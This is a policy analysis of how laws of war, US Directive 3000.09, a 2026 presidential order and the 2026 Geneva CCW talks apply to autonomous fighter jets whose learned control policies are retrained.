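Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones and so fall outside the earlier approval. The directive gives no measure of a substantial difference. A supplier could argue that retraining changes only a network's weights and leaves the algorithm alone, while a reviewer could answer that the weights determine nearly everything the jet does. Officials can avoid this dispute by basing each approval on behaviour. For example, an approval could cover any version that passes a fixed set of tests and never chooses its own targets.

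Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a separate legal review of any new weapon, "means or method of warfare" that a state develops or acquires. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses its own review method and need not publish the result. Australia has joined the protocol, but the United States and Turkey have not. The United States' own policy, Directive 3000.09, requires a similar legal review of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the Defense Department plans to buy or modify.

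Article 36 does not mention modifications. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, advised states in 2006 to review weapons again if they modify them after a first review. If every change to a network's weights counted as a modification, this could require a legal review every few weeks. But if only hardware changes counted, a jet's behavior could change completely without another legal review.

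A better test is whether retraining changes anything the earlier review relied on. Suppose lawyers approved a jet because a person selects every target and a separate monitor confines its shots to a set area. Retraining that only improves how the jet turns would not affect those reasons. If the lawyers instead relied on tests in which the policy held its fire near airliners, those tests would not cover the retrained policy, and the lawyers should review it again. The word "method" could also matter, because if a retrained policy began ramming its opponents, lawyers could treat ramming as a new method of warfare even if they did not regard the software as a new weapon.

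### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The rules described above come from the 2023 text, and an update could change any of them.

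The order favours speed but also sets some demanding standards. AI systems must be robust, which it defines to include performing "outside intended operating conditions", where a learned policy is hardest to predict. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which would bar a supplier from secretly retraining a policy already in service.

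Critics worry that the update will weaken the directive. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that a rapid revision could put US troops and allies at risk, and asked what would reduce that risk if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January Pentagon memo on AI had already "apparently removed" the human judgment requirement. But the directive still contained the requirement at the time.

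Congress may put some of the rules into law, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers a first step. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the annual defense bill would make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill mentions human judgment but does not explain what that would involve. Even so, it would stop a defense secretary from rewriting those testing rules, which is possible while they are only in a directive.

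### The argument from unpredictability

The laws of war also require the people who plan and launch an attack to aim it at a military target, do what is feasible to check the target, and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military gain. To do this, they need some idea of what the weapon will do.

Critics of learned weapons argue that this duty means a person can lawfully use a weapon only if they can foresee its effects well enough to make these judgements. Nobody specified a discovered behaviour, and it may change in a situation that nobody tested, so the critics conclude that a person using a weapon with such behaviour cannot foresee its effects well enough.

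The conclusion depends on how much foresight is enough. Gunners cannot say exactly where a shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter and can judge whether a house is too close to the target. The law accepts this kind of uncertainty because the gunners know its limits. Testers can measure how a learned policy's behaviour varies in the situations they try, but they may not know how much more it could vary in others. The argument is therefore strongest when a policy has wide freedom and faces a situation unlike its tests.

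The ICRC has argued since 2021 that states should ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest. These rules would not ban every learned policy. A policy that only steers the aircraft, within limits that a monitor enforces, might well be predictable enough. But "sufficiently" sets no clear threshold, and neither does "appropriate" in the American directive.

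### How much must a commander foresee?

Human pilots also invent tactics, and no commander can foresee everything a pilot will do. In 1994 two US F-15 pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. The law does not ban human pilots because of such errors, and it would be odd to reject an autonomous aircraft that made fewer of them.

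But a commander has better grounds for predicting what a pilot will do than what a learned policy will do. A pilot who understands the reason for an order can apply the order to a case that nobody mentioned. Jets that carry the same policy could also all make the same new mistake on the same day, which rarely happens with pilots because they differ from one another. A court can try a pilot for a reckless attack, but the people who trained and approved a policy may never have imagined what it did.

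The law largely governs attacks rather than how an aircraft flies. A commander who knows the target, place and time of an attack generally does not need to know whether the jet will bank left or right on the way. Many tactics discovered in simulation, such as a version of the Herbst manoeuvre, therefore raise no special legal problem.

Choosing when to fire differs from choosing a manoeuvre because it affects where the missile flies and who else is nearby. If an operator checks that the sky is clear and approves an attack, but the policy waits two minutes for a better shot, an airliner flying at 250 metres per second could cover 30 kilometres in that time. If the approval expired after 20 seconds, the airliner could cover only 5 kilometres. A short time limit can make the effects of a shot more predictable even if nobody understands the network any better, but the jet may lose some chances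 for a good shot.

Defenders of learned policies also point out that engineers can freeze a policy after training and test that exact version for as long as they like, which nobody can do with a pilot. A frozen policy cannot pick up new habits in service, but it can still meet situations that the tests missed, and an enemy will look for them. KataGo was frozen when researchers trained an opponent that beat it almost every time. An air force that wants new software every few weeks will also not keep a version frozen for long. Long testing justifies confidence in situations like those tested, so commanders should keep the jet to such situations where they can.

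If nobody can foresee every shot, a person with a veto might still stop the bad ones at long range. An operator who needs ten seconds to understand and refuse a proposed shot can stop a launch that takes half a minute to set up, but not a burst of gunfire that lasts one second. Directive 3000.09 requires an operator-supervised weapon to let people intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a stop button that nobody can press in time would not meet this requirement.

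At close range, one approval has to cover every shot in the fight. This is reasonable when everything within the jet's weapons range is a lawful target, but much harder to defend when a friendly fighter or an airliner may fly into range.

### Airliners, friendly aircraft and peacetime encounters

Air combat is in some ways an easier setting for autonomous weapons than a city. An enemy fighter aircraft in a war is nearly always a lawful target, and software for fighting other aircraft does not have to pick out soldiers among civilians. But missiles that miss and aircraft that are hit fall to the ground, so the risk to civilians also depends on what is below.

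A single mistake in the air can also kill hundreds of people. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290. People made both decisions, so human control does not guarantee safety. Both airliners were wrongly identified, an error that improving a policy's flying would not correct.

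Friendly aircraft are harder to protect with simple limits than airliners are. A commander can often choose an area with no airliners, but a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is meant to fly beside crewed fighters. In a large fight the two sides mix, and a rule against firing near friendly aircraft could prevent the CCA from defending them.

Peacetime encounters also carry a risk of collision. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Nobody had fired a shot, so a rule that a person must approve every shot would not have prevented the collision.

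A policy trained only for combat could be dangerous in such an encounter. If it got behind a foreign aircraft and pointed its nose at it, as it had in training, the other pilot could take this for the start of an attack. If the other side also flew a learned policy, each policy would face an opponent unlike any it had trained against, and neither government could be sure how the two would react.

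Directive 3000.09 does little about this because it concerns the use of force and does not apply to unarmed aircraft. An air force would need separate peacetime rules on how close a jet may fly to another aircraft, and when it may point its nose at that aircraft or lock onto it with radar. A safety monitor could enforce many of these rules if someone specifies whether the country is at war.

### The UN vote and the Geneva conference

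States negotiate over autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its parties can add protocols restricting particular weapons, but they decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and on 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee called on the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), and China abstained.

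The vote does not show how many of the 163 states want a binding treaty, because an "instrument" can also be a set of voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a better measure, a count the campaign group made midway through the CCW's review conference in November. The 98 states are still a large majority of the CCW's membership.

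The conference opened on 16 November. The fullest account of what it decided comes from a Japanese news site, in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). States had several proposals for the next stage of work by a group of government experts:

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
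| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair, from Peru | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The adopted decision avoids the word "negotiate", but the experts must recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. That recommendation requires consensus, so the states that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a treaty recommendation in 2028.

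Accounts differ on who prevented it. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarising a Guardian report, blames Russian objections during a session that ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swissinfo report that names the United States among the opponents. Both accounts can be true, and the conference's final document names no one.

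Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. There was some progress, since the experts must now write an instrument, whereas before they only had to collect "elements" for one. But Stop Killer Robots had urged states before the conference to reject a mandate with no specified outcome as a "meaningless waste of resources", and the adopted mandate doesn't say whether the instrument will be legally binding.

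### What the governments want

The United States argues that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It adds that good use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision has some force, because a treaty that described today's training methods would soon be outdated. But a treaty could require a result, such as a new review whenever retraining changes a weapon's behaviour, and leave the methods to each state.

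Russia also prefers open-ended discussion and voluntary guidelines, according to Løvold. The treaty's supporters want a deadline because years of discussion have produced no rules. The CCW's most recent protocol dates from 2003. Belgium warned before the conference that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would damage confidence in the CCW.

China's position is harder to classify. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it said it was concerned about weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that learn by themselves during use in ways that exceed human expectations. A jet with an off switch and a control policy that engineers freeze before flight would not fit that description. A ban on those terms would therefore exempt almost all the aircraft now being tested.

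A protocol would bind only the states that joined it. 日本時事新聞 argues that this supports Japan's preference for rules that include the major powers, because Japan could otherwise accept limits that its neighbours do not. A treaty without the United States would not bind the American CCA programme. Supporters can point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before anyone used it in war and had 111 parties by May 2026. The comparison only partly helps them, because air forces are spending far more on uncrewed jets and expect much more from them.

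### What the draft text covers

The November conference endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed in September. According to 日本時事新聞, these elements cover weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, but exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides both the specific target and the timing.

The Geneva text treats timing differently from the American Directive 3000.09. If an operator selects an enemy fighter and a learned policy decides when to shoot, the jet is semi-autonomous under the directive. It would not qualify for the Geneva exclusion, because the operator did not decide the timing. Whether the Geneva text would then cover the jet depends on whether the jet still counts as selecting its target, and lawyers could argue either way.

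The elements call for a responsible human chain of command, limits on target type, area and duration, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. People remain responsible for its use. The measures most relevant to learned behaviour guard against bias in data and AI models, and against people relying too much on a machine. These are useful, but neither addresses a policy that behaves well in tests and differently in a new situation. None of the measures that 日本時事新聞 lists sets a standard for testing a learned policy or requires a new review after retraining.

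The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles and had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict. It said a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not get into the final text. The experts meet again on 1 March 2027. They might agree more easily on a rule on testing than on a ban, because the 2023 American directive already requires the country's own forces to test for unanticipated behaviour.
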